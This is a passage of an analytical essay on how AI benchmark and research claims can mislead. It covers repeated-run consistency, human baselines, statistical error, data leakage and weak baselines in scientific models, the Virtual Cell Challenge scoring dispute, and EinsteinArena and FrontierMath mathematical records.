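ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that the model is a general intelligence. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world problems.

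### Solving a problem once and solving it every time

A model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next, and an average score doesn't show how often this happens. Suppose a benchmark's maker runs each problem five times and reports an average of 30%. The model might solve 30% of the problems every time and never solve the rest. Or it might have a 30% chance of solving each problem on each run, in which case it would solve about 83% of them at least once (1 − 0.7⁵) but only about 0.2% all five times (0.3⁵). A scientist who needs a dependable assistant would want to know which of these describes the model.

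Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) gives enough detail to show what a benchmark score can leave out. BioMysteryBench has 99 questions about real biological data, such as which gene a researcher disabled in a set of samples. The answers come from known facts about the samples, so a question can have a definite answer even if no expert can find it. Up to five experts tried each question. For 76 questions, at least one expert found the answer, and no expert solved the other 23. Claude then tried every question five times.

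Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 77.4% on the 76 questions that people could solve and 23.5% on the 23 hard questions. It was also much less consistent on the hard ones. Of the questions it solved at least once, it solved 86% of the first group in at least four of five attempts, compared with 44% of the hard group. It solved another 44% of the hard group only once or twice.

The published percentages imply that Opus solved nine of the 23 hard questions at least once. In five attempts at each question, it solved four of the nine at least four times, one three times, and four once or twice. From the same runs, Anthropic could have announced that the model solved 39% of the hard questions (at least once), 23.5% (on average) or 17% (at least four times in five). Anthropic used the average, which is a reasonable choice, and also published the breakdown. Claude Mythos Preview came up with the breakdown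 itself after Anthropic asked it to analyse the results, and Anthropic thought its analysis was sound.

Failed attempts matter little when a formal proof can confirm the one that worked. A biologist who asks five times which virus infected a patient, and gets several different answers, has no such check and may not know which to believe. Opus partly addresses this by trying several methods on an uncertain question and choosing the answer they agree on. But people most want help with hard questions, where they are least able to spot a wrong answer.

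### Which people the model beat

Anthropic wrote that Claude outperforms panels of five experts on some of the hard questions. This is true, partly because of how the company sorted the questions. The hard set contains only questions that every expert had failed, so the experts' score on it is zero by definition, and a model would beat them by getting a single question right. A fair comparison would need questions chosen without looking at the experts' answers. At least one expert solved about 77% of all 99 questions, but that score is hard for a model to match because it credits the experts with the best answer in the group.

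ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games in ARC-AGI-3, while OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48%. These figures are compatible because the first means that people were able to solve every game, while the second also depends on how many moves each tester needed. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of moves among those who finished each level as its baseline. The baseline excludes people who gave up or failed, so matching it means doing better than the average tester.

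Microsoft's results in medicine show how much the rules for the human participants can matter. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft's June 2025 announcement, reported that its system MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85.5% of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. In MAI-DxO, a language model acts as a panel of doctors discussing the case. The system starts with a short description of the patient, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to a diagnosis. A group of 21 physicians from the United States and Britain followed the same procedure and averaged 20%.

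The physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or AI tools. Microsoft disclosed this restriction and defended it as a way to measure unaided human performance. The cases had also been published, so a physician with a search engine might have found the answers. But in practice doctors look things up, and a general practitioner would normally refer such patients to a specialist. "Four times as accurate as doctors" was therefore true only of generalists working without help on exceptionally hard cases.

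Microsoft's study, published in *Science* in October 2026, was fairer to the physicians. According to the company's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), generalists with reference materials were right on 36% of very hard cases from the same journal, and MAI-DxO was right on 83%. On more typical emergency cases, physicians scored 47% and MAI-DxO scored 80%.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Difference |
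|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard, no reference materials for physicians (2025) | 85.5% | 20% | 65.5 points |
| Very hard, with reference materials (2026) | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| More typical emergency cases (2026) | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

The reference materials probably explain some of the physicians' 16-point improvement between the two studies, but the participants and other details may also have changed. In the bottom row, which is the most relevant to ordinary care, MAI-DxO's lead is half what it was in the 2025 announcement but still large.

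All of these patients were simulated. In the 2025 benchmark, a language model held the case file and answered questions, and when someone ordered a test the real doctors had never run, it made up a plausible result. A high score is strong evidence that a system can choose questions and tests sensibly and reason from a clear written record to the right diagnosis. But real patients forget symptoms, contradict themselves and need a physical examination. Many also have nothing seriously wrong, and a set of difficult cases can't show how often a system would send healthy people for unnecessary tests. To find out whether MAI-DxO improves anyone's health, researchers would have to run a trial in clinics, preferably one that includes doctors working with the system.

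### How sure the number is

Even if everybody agrees on the tasks, the harness and the human comparison, a score is still an estimate from a limited number of questions. Treat each question as an independent draw that the model gets right with probability *p*. One question then adds a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and the average over *n* questions has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

About 95% of the time, the score will fall within two standard errors of the model's true success rate on questions of that kind.

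In March 2024 Anthropic announced that its model Claude 3 Opus had scored 86.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 academic subjects, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Chan, who uses this example in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, puts the test at about 16,000 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.27 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here about 0.38 points. The announced lead of 0.4 points is therefore only about one standard error, and two equally good models would show a gap at least that large nearly 30% of the time.

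On a test with 50 questions, the same success rate would have a standard error of 4.8 points, and the difference between two models would have a standard error of 6.8 points. Each question would be worth two points, so two models could not differ by 0.4 points. A developer would need a lead of about 13 points before luck became an unlikely explanation.

Comparing the models question by question narrows the error, because many questions are easy or hard for both and only those that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If *b* is the number that only the first model gets right and *c* the number that only the second does, the lead is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is close to √(*b* + *c*)/*n* when the lead is small. A lead of 0.4 points on 16,000 questions is 64 questions. If the models' results differed on 1,600 questions, the standard error would be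 0.25 points and the lead would still be inconclusive. If they differed on only 640, the standard error would be 0.16 points, and a lead of about two and a half standard errors is fairly good evidence of a real difference.

Such a comparison requires both models' answers to every question. Anthropic took GPT-4's score from OpenAI's announcement a year earlier, although OpenAI had since released a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo. Chan notes that GPT-4 Turbo did better than Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had scores, though Opus seemed slightly better in everyday use.

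The formula also accounts only for chance in which questions are on the test, not for differences in how developers ask them. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU after asking the model to reason step by step. The rival models in the comparison were not given that instruction. Without it, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, according to Chan. The instruction added 1.5 points, nearly four times the gap between Opus and GPT-4, and a larger test would not have removed that advantage.

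Repeated runs can make a result look more certain than it is. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 30% on BioMysteryBench's 23 hard questions, with five attempts at each. Treating the 115 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 4.3 points. But if the model always solved or always failed each question, the extra runs would add no information, and the standard error would be 9.6 points. Anthropic's error bars come from resampling the attempts within each question, so they show how much the average would vary if Claude tried the same 23 questions again, but not how much it would vary with 23 new ones.

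### Large gains are hard to explain away

Scores are still meaningful. Chan, who answers the question in his title with "Of course not", still thinks that a large gap between two models usually means the higher-scoring one is better. Desai and colleagues found that different capability tests rank models similarly, which they would not do if the rankings were mostly noise. Work outside the benchmarks also confirms high scores in mathematics. When OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its models were also proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

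The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) is better evidence than most benchmarks because its tasks are whole jobs. It consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

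With 240 projects, the standard error of the 41.3% is about 3.2 points, so luck can't account for a rise of nearly 39 points. Better harnesses, the software around the model, may have contributed, but a client who receives finished work has little reason to care which of the two improved. The projects came with a clear brief and all the necessary files, so the score doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of all freelance work. Anthropic also ran Fable at a high effort setting, and the model's work still fell short of the professional's on nearly three projects in five.

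## Weak baselines and leaked data in tests of scientific models

When developers build a model for one science, for example to predict how cells respond to a drug, they often assemble the test themselves and choose the baselines. The model's score can be accurate but misleading, either because the baselines were weak or because the training data included something close to the test data.

### How leakage raises a score

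Researchers test a model on items they kept out of its training. *Leakage* means that information about those items reaches the model anyway. If a hospital has several scans of each patient and researchers split the scans at random into training and test sets, many patients will have scans in both. The model can then do well by recognising the patient instead of the disease. Closely related proteins or chemicals in both sets cause the same problem.

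A hypothetical model predicts whether a molecule is toxic. Of the 1,000 molecules in its test set, 300 are nearly identical to molecules it trained on. It classifies 98% of those correctly and 65% of the other 700, for 294 + 455 = 749 correct answers, so the paper reports an accuracy of about 75%.

If a share *d* of the test items are near-duplicates, and the model's accuracy is *a* on those and *b* on the rest, the reported score is *da* + (1 − *d*)*b*. This exceeds *b* by *d*(*a* − *b*), which here is 0.3 × 33, or about 10 points. A larger test with the same share of duplicates would have a smaller standard error, but the score would still exceed *b* by about 10 points.

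Leakage can also reverse the ranking of a model and a simple baseline. If a rule based on a few chemical properties gets 70% of both groups right, the model scores 5 points higher than the rule in the paper but 5 points lower on unfamiliar molecules.

The 75% figure is a fair estimate for chemists who will use the model on a similar mix of familiar and unfamiliar molecules, but anyone exploring new chemistry should expect 65%. Developers can avoid the confusion by keeping closely related molecules on the same side of the split, or by reporting results for familiar and unfamiliar molecules separately.

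Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, collected published cases of leakage and similar errors. Their first compilation covered 294 papers in 17 fields, according to McGreivy and Hakim's *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024). Three years after that compilation, in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan reported about 650 papers with leakage in 30 fields. One line of research claimed to predict the onset of civil war with a score well above 90%, on a scale where random guessing would score 50%, but the high score was due to leakage.

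The count of 650 can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many papers reviewers examined across all those fields. Kapoor and Narayanan believe the count is far too low. Most of the fields are medical, which they attribute to medical researchers checking one another's work more carefully. They also describe how leakage can harm researchers who avoid it. Frustrated researchers told them that journals won't publish models without leakage, because those models can't beat a "state of the art" that rests on an error.

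### Neural networks against standard fluid solvers

Engineers usually simulate a fluid by dividing space into a grid and calculating the flow one time step at a time. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. A trained neural network can approximate the answer quickly, and many researchers have reported networks that run tens or thousands of times faster than standard solvers.

McGreivy and Hakim found 82 papers up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve fluid-related equations and compared its speed with that of a standard method. In 76 of them, the researchers claimed that machine learning outperformed the standard method, but 60 of those 76 (79%) used a weak baseline. Another two may have done so, and 14 made what McGreivy and Hakim considered a fair comparison. The fair comparisons tended to show smaller gains.

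A common mistake was to time the network against a much more accurate solver, often the one that had produced its training data. A solver runs faster when it is allowed to be less accurate. In two dimensions, a grid that is eight times coarser in each direction has 64 times fewer cells, and the solver can usually take time steps eight times longer, so it does about 512 times less work without any change of method. McGreivy and Hakim therefore insist on comparing methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. They also want the baseline to be an efficient method for the equation being solved, since a poor choice can be orders of magnitude slower than the best one.

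They reran ten of the comparisons, mostly from highly cited papers, with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. The network in the most-cited paper went from 1,000 times faster than the standard method to 7 times faster, which is still a real gain. Another network went from 24 times faster to 10 times slower.

Researchers also seem to leave out unfavourable comparisons. McGreivy and Hakim randomly sampled 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which specialists know to be slower than standard solvers for this kind of problem. Only 5 of the 60 abstracts mentioned how the speed compared, while 61 of the 76 abstracts did so in papers that claimed to outperform standard solvers.

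The review covers one area of physics and predates the current generation of AI. McGreivy and Hakim relied on their own judgment of the baselines, though the ten reruns support it.

### Predicting the effect of a gene change

A gene's *expression* is roughly how much RNA a cell makes from it. Biologists can turn a gene up or down, which they call a *perturbation*, and measure how the expression of thousands of other genes changes. They can't test every gene in every type of cell, so several groups are building "virtual cells", models that predict these changes. Many are *foundation models*, large networks that developers train on data from millions of cells and then adapt to particular tasks.

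Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models. Their first test used an experiment in which biologists had turned up 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. The baseline for a pair A and B was simple addition:

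predicted expression = expression with A + expression with B − expression in untreated cells

All seven models had a substantially larger error than this sum, which uses no data on pairs. Addition can't predict cases where two genes together do something that their separate effects don't suggest, but none of the models identified those cases better than a baseline that always predicts no change.

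A second test covered the effects of perturbing genes that were not perturbed in the training data. None of the five models that could make such predictions consistently beat a baseline that ignores which gene is perturbed and always predicts the average of all the perturbations in the training data. For most genes, three of the foundation models predicted about the same expression whatever the perturbation.

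Earlier papers reached more favorable conclusions partly because their baselines were weaker. According to Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, the linear model that scGPT's developers used for comparison appears to have predicted no change for any unseen gene. For single genes, *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared GEARS, another of the seven, with an older deep-learning model, a no-change rule and a model of gene networks. It did not include the average, which proved hard to beat.

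Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the original developers to review their code, so they are less likely to have run the models badly. They used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines. But *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also found a simple method that beat the best deep models. *Systema*, which used ten datasets, found that averages did about as well as three established methods.

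### The case against the metrics

Defenders of the models replied that the scoring was at fault. This is plausible, because average error can favor a prediction that misses every real change. Suppose a perturbation changes 30 genes out of 10,000 by one unit each. A prediction of no change is wrong about all 30, but its average error over all the genes is only 0.003. A model that gets those 30 exactly right and is off by 0.01 on each of the others has an average error of about 0.01, more than three times as large, even though it found all the changes a biologist wanted to know about.

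Averages have a further advantage because perturbed cells tend to differ from untreated ones in shared ways, whichever gene the biologists changed, and the average captures these shared differences. Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber discussed this in 2025 workshop slides from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL). One remedy is to score predictions against the average perturbed cell instead of the untreated one, so that only gene-specific effects count.

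In October 2025 Henry Miller and colleagues published *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. They looked for metrics that clearly separate a prediction known to be good from an uninformative one, and found that the models beat the simple baselines on those metrics. Shift Bioscience, where Miller leads machine learning, says the work used 14 datasets and supports using virtual cells to find drug targets. The company has a stake in that conclusion, but the argument about metrics doesn't depend on who makes it.

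The two findings are compatible because a model can predict to some extent which genes respond while getting the overall expression levels badly wrong. A biologist choosing which gene to study next mainly needs to know which genes respond, whereas someone who wants to replace an experiment also needs accurate expression levels. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out" and recommends choosing metrics to suit the intended use.

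Newer models have narrowed the dispute but not ended it. *OCCAM*, a model from November 2026, came first in 8 of 12 comparisons with other trained models, but in only 5 of 12 once its developers included simple baselines. It told perturbations apart better than any baseline did. In one cell line, however, all five trained models predicted expression levels with errors at least ten times as large as those from simply predicting the untreated average. In *The Delta Gap*, also from November 2026, a trivial linear baseline beat every deep variant tested.

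On December 1, 2026, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania reported a clearer improvement in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*. They compared their model with eight other methods in 32 settings. Because repeated experiments never agree perfectly, they expressed scores as a share of the signal that a prediction could capture. On their main measure, CellGemma captured 49%, compared with 33% for the average response and 31% for the best published model with similarly broad coverage. CellGemma starts from the average response, the baseline that had matched or beaten earlier models, and learns how each case departs from it.

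The team also used CellGemma to pick compounds that might make thyroid cancer cells easier for engineered immune cells to attack. Some of the compounds worked in the laboratory, though the effects varied between cell lines. None of the perturbations tested had appeared in the training or evaluation data, so the results are good evidence that the model can suggest useful experiments, but they don't show how often its suggestions will work.

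### The Virtual Cell Challenge

A public competition with hidden test data should prevent leakage and hand-picked baselines. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, held the first Virtual Cell Challenge in 2025. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions of how human embryonic stem cells respond when biologists turn down particular genes.

Arc combined three scores. The first measured the average error in expression over all genes, the second checked whether a model had identified the genes that change, and the third, the "perturbation discrimination score", checked whether each prediction was closer to its own true result than to the results of other perturbations. Almost every model did worse than the baseline on average error, but Arc did not penalise teams for how much worse, which removed the main restraint on unrealistic predictions. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part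 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reports that participants greatly raised their scores by transforming their data, for instance by increasing its variance, and that in some cases transformed random data scored higher than the top models.

Some algebra shows how exaggeration affects the discrimination score. Let *pᵢ* be the predicted change in gene *i* and *yᵢ* the true change. The score uses the distance Σ|*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*|. If a team multiplies its predictions by a large number *c*, the distance becomes

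*c* Σ|*pᵢ*| − Σ sign(*pᵢ*) *yᵢ*

The first term is the same for every true result the prediction is compared with, so only the second term affects the ranking. That term depends on whether the model predicted the right directions, and the predicted sizes no longer matter. A team that predicts directions well but sizes poorly therefore improves its score by scaling up the sizes it predicts. Team Outlier analysed this behaviour in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score* (2025), used such scaling in its own entry and finished third.

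The organisers replied in Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* that this "isn't a bug per se" but a consequence of geometry in many dimensions, and that teams still needed real biological signal to score well on changed genes. That is a reasonable defence of the final ranking, though the second-placed team openly built its method around the discrimination score, which carried about twice the weight of the score for changed genes. Arc also added a $100,000 prize for the best average rank across seven metrics. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes how a simple method from 1970 led the competition for a while and finished 15th.

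Arc acknowledged that the models were "not yet consistently outperforming naive baselines across all metrics", and the winners said much the same about purely AI-based approaches.

Arc made the task harder for 2026 and used six metrics, according to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026). Teams had to predict responses in cell lines for which they had seen only untreated cells, but they could train on any other data. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that public data from one other cell line already covered 277 of the 300 genes in the test. The rules allowed teams to use such data, and nobody had seen the test cells perturbed, so this isn't leakage. But a high score shows that a model can carry known effects over to new cells, not that it can predict the effects of unstudied genes.

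The top five teams all started from measured responses in other cells and adjusted them. Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, won with a score of 0.4399, and the runner-up scored 0.3348. In the headline of its press release, Illumina (2026) credits its Billion Cell Atlas, a large collection of such measurements. That fits what the other leading teams did. The runners-up, two independent researchers, assembled 222 public datasets.

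According to DeepTech深科技, Arc's analysis found that the ten leading models on the validation data predicted responses that were too similar across cell lines. For the same perturbed gene, the similarity was 0.77 to 0.89, compared with 0.55 in the real measurements. In those measurements, a perturbation typically changed 22 to 44 genes significantly, but Illumina's model predicted about 500. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said the models still added little to a direct measurement from another cell line.

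Small technical choices could also alter the ranking below first place. Changing only how a team generated individual cells from the same predicted averages could shift its score by 0.004, about twice the gap between third and fourth place.

### The dispute over DNA models

DNA models predict what a sequence of genetic letters does, or how a mutation would change that. Arc trained Evo 2 on genomes from across the tree of life, and reported in February 2025 that the model could tell harmless from potentially harmful mutations in the breast cancer gene BRCA1 with over 90% accuracy. That June, Google DeepMind reported that its model AlphaGenome matched or beat the best outside models on 24 of 26 tests of predicting mutations' effects.

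Readers need a baseline to interpret either result. If 80% of the mutations in a test are harmless, a rule that calls every mutation harmless is 80% accurate. 24 wins out of 26 shows that a model is better than competing models, but not that it is accurate enough for a doctor to rely on.

Anshul Kundaje, a computational biologist at Stanford University, says that "bad benchmarks propagate". According to Briefly's *Is your AI benchmark lying to you?*, a summary of a feature in *Nature*, he complains that researchers make questionable claims about AI models that take months to verify and often turn out to be false because of poorly defined benchmarks. Other people then reuse those benchmarks and spread their errors. His complaint is about AI in science generally, not Evo 2 or AlphaGenome in particular.

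Steven Salzberg, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins University, criticizes DNA models in *AI badly needs a dose of skepticism* (2026). He argues that DNA alone can't determine how genes behave, because heart cells and neurons contain the same DNA but use it differently. This is a strong objection to any model that makes the same prediction for every cell type, but a weaker one to AlphaGenome, which was trained on laboratory measurements from many cell types and makes separate predictions for them.

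Salzberg also considers the claims largely unfalsifiable, since the genome has three billion letters and nobody will test billions of mutations, but testing a sample would be enough. A random sample of 1,000 would give an accuracy estimate with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, and biologists have already measured thousands of BRCA1 mutations in a single study. Choosing the sample is harder. Most random mutations do little, so a rule that always predicts no effect would do well, while results from a few well-studied disease genes may not apply to the rest of the genome.

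He makes a stronger point when he objects that nobody has independently verified the predictions in the recent papers, and that the models might do badly on new datasets. He also says he has yet to see a DNA model do anything beyond reproducing what was already known, but there is at least one counterexample. In September 2025, researchers at Arc and Stanford reported that they had made working viruses from genomes designed with Evo models. That result is impressive, but it doesn't test predictions about human mutations.

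Salzberg's essay includes an example of a missing baseline from outside genetics. The developers of the AI Scientist submitted three of its papers to a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. One was accepted, and they presented this as a milestone. Three typical submissions would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.3³).

Researchers can check predictions about unstudied biology, but they get little reward for it. *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (Thomas, 2025) describes a model that trained on 22 million enzymes and predicted the functions of 450 unknown ones. The paper presenting the model appeared in *Nature Communications* and drew 22,000 views. Other researchers then found hundreds of wrong predictions, but their preprint got far less attention.

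## How evaluation platforms check, rank and promote results

Checking AI results earns individual researchers little, but some organisations now do it as their main work. An evaluation platform's staff choose problems, test the answers, rank the AI systems and announce the results. They need money to pay for good problems, and early access to new models if they want to publish scores on launch day. AI developers provide the access and often some of the money. A platform also needs attention, which usually comes from broken records rather than failed attempts. Its staff therefore have some reason to make results sound important, but they also need people to keep believing the results they publish.

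### EinsteinArena and the 604 balls

On March 19, 2026, Together AI, which sells computing power for running AI models, launched EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents work on open mathematical problems. In *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) wrote that by May the agents had set 11 records, each "better than any previous human or AI solutions".

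The problems come from a collection that Google DeepMind used to test AlphaEvolve, its agent for writing and improving programs. In each one, agents search for a mathematical object with the highest or lowest possible score. A public Python program called a verifier scores each submission, and agents can download it to test their ideas before submitting. The leaderboard shows each agent's best solution. To take first place, an agent must beat the leader by a minimum margin, so that rounding differences can't change the ranking. Agents can also download the leading solution and discuss it in a forum, so one agent can continue another's work.

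The best-known result concerns the kissing number, the largest number of non-overlapping balls that can touch a central ball of the same size. It is 6 in two dimensions and 12 in three. Nobody knows the exact number in 11 dimensions, and for about 40 years the best known arrangement had 582 balls. Mikhail Ganzhinov raised this to 592 in 2022, and AlphaEvolve then raised it to 593, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports.

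If the balls have radius 1, their centres are at distance 2 from the middle, and two balls with centres *x* and *y* don't overlap if ‖*x* − *y*‖ ≥ 2. Since ‖*x* − *y*‖² = 8 − 2*x*·*y*, this is the same as *x*·*y* ≤ 2. The verifier adds up all the overlaps, and only a total of exactly zero counts as a solution.

On April 8 an agent called alpha_omega_agents submitted an arrangement with a small overlap. Other agents reduced the overlap to about 10⁻⁵⁰, which ordinary computer arithmetic can't distinguish from zero, so the staff had to make the verifier more precise overnight. It now works with 80 digits. An agent called KawaiiCorgi then found that most of the products *x*·*y* were almost whole numbers. It rounded the arrangement to make them exactly whole, which gave a valid solution with 594 balls. By April 11 agents had reached 604 balls.

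Bianchi and colleagues published a formula for all 604 centres, so anyone can check the 182,106 pairs. Other researchers have accepted the result. *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026), a mathematics paper from Nazarbayev University, lists it among the recent records in dimensions where no one had improved the record for decades. According to *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026), another multi-agent system, the Station, has since produced exact 604-point arrangements and theorems about their structure.

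Bianchi and colleagues write that agents collaborating in the open reached 594, "after which we had agents build on their result". Ten of the 11 extra balls therefore came after the team had put agents to work on an extension, though that extension did rely on the rounding trick. Together AI nevertheless presents the record as the product of the open collaboration.

### Eleven records of very different sizes

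The kissing number counts as one record, and so does each of the other ten. Bianchi and colleagues' table of results includes these:

| Problem | Previous best | EinsteinArena's best, May 2026 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem | 0.92129 | 0.99490 | 8.0% |
| Flat polynomials | 1.34093 | 1.28093 | 4.5% |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | 593 | 604 | 1.9% |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.9610 | 0.9626 | 0.17% |
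| First autocorrelation inequality | 1.5028629 | 1.5028609 | 0.00013% |
| Circles in a rectangle | 2.365832133 | 2.365832255 | 0.000005% |

Five of the 11 improvements are smaller than 0.002%. An earlier list, Together AI's *EinsteinArena state-of-the-art results* (2026), counted a new record for the first autocorrelation inequality when the bound fell from 1.50286290 to 1.50286286. The bound is an upper limit on an unknown constant that describes how evenly a function can overlap with a shifted mirror image of itself. Mathematicians have proved that the constant is at least 1.28, so the new record closed less than a five-millionth of the gap between the two limits.

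A tiny improvement can matter if it comes from a new idea, and a large one can be unimportant. The largest improvement in the table is a good example. The prime number theorem, proved in 1896, states that the number of primes up to *x*, divided by *x*/log *x*, tends to 1. The task is to find a finite set of coefficients that gives a lower bound on that limit by an older and more elementary method. Mathematicians have therefore known the limit itself for 130 years. The "previous best", which the table attributes to AlphaEvolve, equals the value that Pafnuty Chebyshev obtained by hand around 1850:

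(log 2)/2 + (log 3)/3 + (log 5)/5 − (log 30)/30 ≈ 0.92129

In 1980 Harold Diamond and Paul Erdős proved that Chebyshev's method can get arbitrarily close to 1. Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that people already had "substantially better" solutions to this problem and give this as a reason for choosing it. They don't show that the agents' 0.99490 beats those solutions, so they have no basis for counting it as better than any previous human solution.

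According to its footnotes, Together AI compares new results with the best publicly available solution and excludes better results that other researchers reported without releasing a solution. This rule is sensible for a leaderboard because nobody can run a verifier on an unpublished solution. But it means that two of the 13 records on the April list were worse than results already reported elsewhere. For the second autocorrelation inequality, where higher is better, the company listed 0.961206 although another group had reported 0.96258. By May an agent had reached 0.962643, which beat the other group's figure by only about 0.00006, whereas the table implies a gain of 0.0016.

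Together AI's announcement of April 13, *EinsteinArena* (2026), and the May table both count 11 records, but two of the April records are missing from the May table and two others have replaced them. For the Erdős minimum overlap problem, Together AI's own agents held the record in April and no visiting agent had beaten it, so this record is no evidence that open collaboration works. Another system, SimpleTES, later found a better solution. Bianchi and colleagues disclose this in a footnote but still count the record.

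Passing the verifier does not always prove that a solution is valid, either. A solution to the prime number problem must satisfy an inequality for every *x* from 1 upward, but the verifier tests only 10 million random values in a limited range. If the inequality fails on one ten-millionth of that range, the verifier has about a 37% chance of missing the failure.

The verifier also doesn't show who did the work, and EinsteinArena doesn't require people who run agents to identify themselves. Together AI's announcement describes a student who "actively collaborated with Claude" on the second autocorrelation inequality and gave it suggestions. That is a fine way to do mathematics, but readers can't tell how many of the other records involved similar help.

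### Grading importance in advance

The research organisation Epoch AI tried to deal with the problem of importance before any AI had solved anything on its list. In early 2026 it released 14 unsolved research problems, each with a program that can check a proposed solution. Professional mathematicians contributed the problems and rated how much a solution would matter. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* calls this "a preregistration of the interestingness" of the problems. The list later grew to about 50, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines the grades as follows:

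| Grade | What it means |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least two teams have worked on the problem, which is at least ten years old, but it is no priority for a large research programme |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical work were of this standard |
| Major advance | A typical mathematician in a broad field, such as number theory, would take note |
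| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any field would want to know about it |

Epoch AI also listed in advance ways a solution could mean less than it seemed to. A person might have supplied the main idea, or an overlooked paper might already contain most of the solution. A company might have paid for an enormous computer search that needed little insight. The checking program might also accept something weaker than the contributor intended.

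Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got the first solution from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes the problem as a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson. It concerns hypergraphs, which are collections of sets of points. The goal is to use as many points as possible while avoiding a pattern in which one can choose more than *n* of the points and some of the sets so that each chosen point is in exactly one chosen set. Mathematicians had a construction for every *n*, and the model had to improve on it by a constant factor.

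Brian had placed the problem in the lowest grade. According to Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, he estimated that five to ten mathematicians had seriously tried it, that an expert would need one to three months, and that a standard specialist journal would publish a solution. He called the result "an exciting solution to a problem I find very interesting". He had wondered whether the approach used in the solution might work, but it had seemed hard to carry out.

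The headline of AI Minor News Flash's *Shocking Breakthrough* (2026) uses "breakthrough", the name of Epoch AI's highest grade, for a problem that Epoch AI had placed in its lowest grade. The article itself accurately reports that an expert had confirmed the solution and planned a paper. A reader who knows the grades can spot the exaggeration immediately, which would have been much harder if Epoch AI had graded the problem only after it was solved.

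Others corrected the hype but made new mistakes. The anonymous blogger extrasmall0, in *Moderately Interesting*, compared the headline with the score, which was one problem solved out of 15, in the lowest grade. But the blogger wrongly called this the first open problem any AI had solved. The blogger also thought that people had supplied the search strategy, which Epoch AI's later tests make unlikely. In Epoch AI's own harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each solved the problem in two of four attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved it in one. Three other models, including the older GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, failed every time.

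The grades are opinions, and the checking programs have faults. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their checking programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. It also estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto helped choose the problems. In the editorial board's commentary in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, he writes that people can judge a record-breaking result only in retrospect, by asking whether the model did something new or just scaled up existing ideas or computing power. He concludes that "human review will still be essential".

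As of August 2026, AI had solved no problems in the top two grades, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, which also said the remaining Millennium Prize Problems were as far out of reach for AI as for people. OpenAI posted its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026.

### FrontierMath Erdős and the value of published failures

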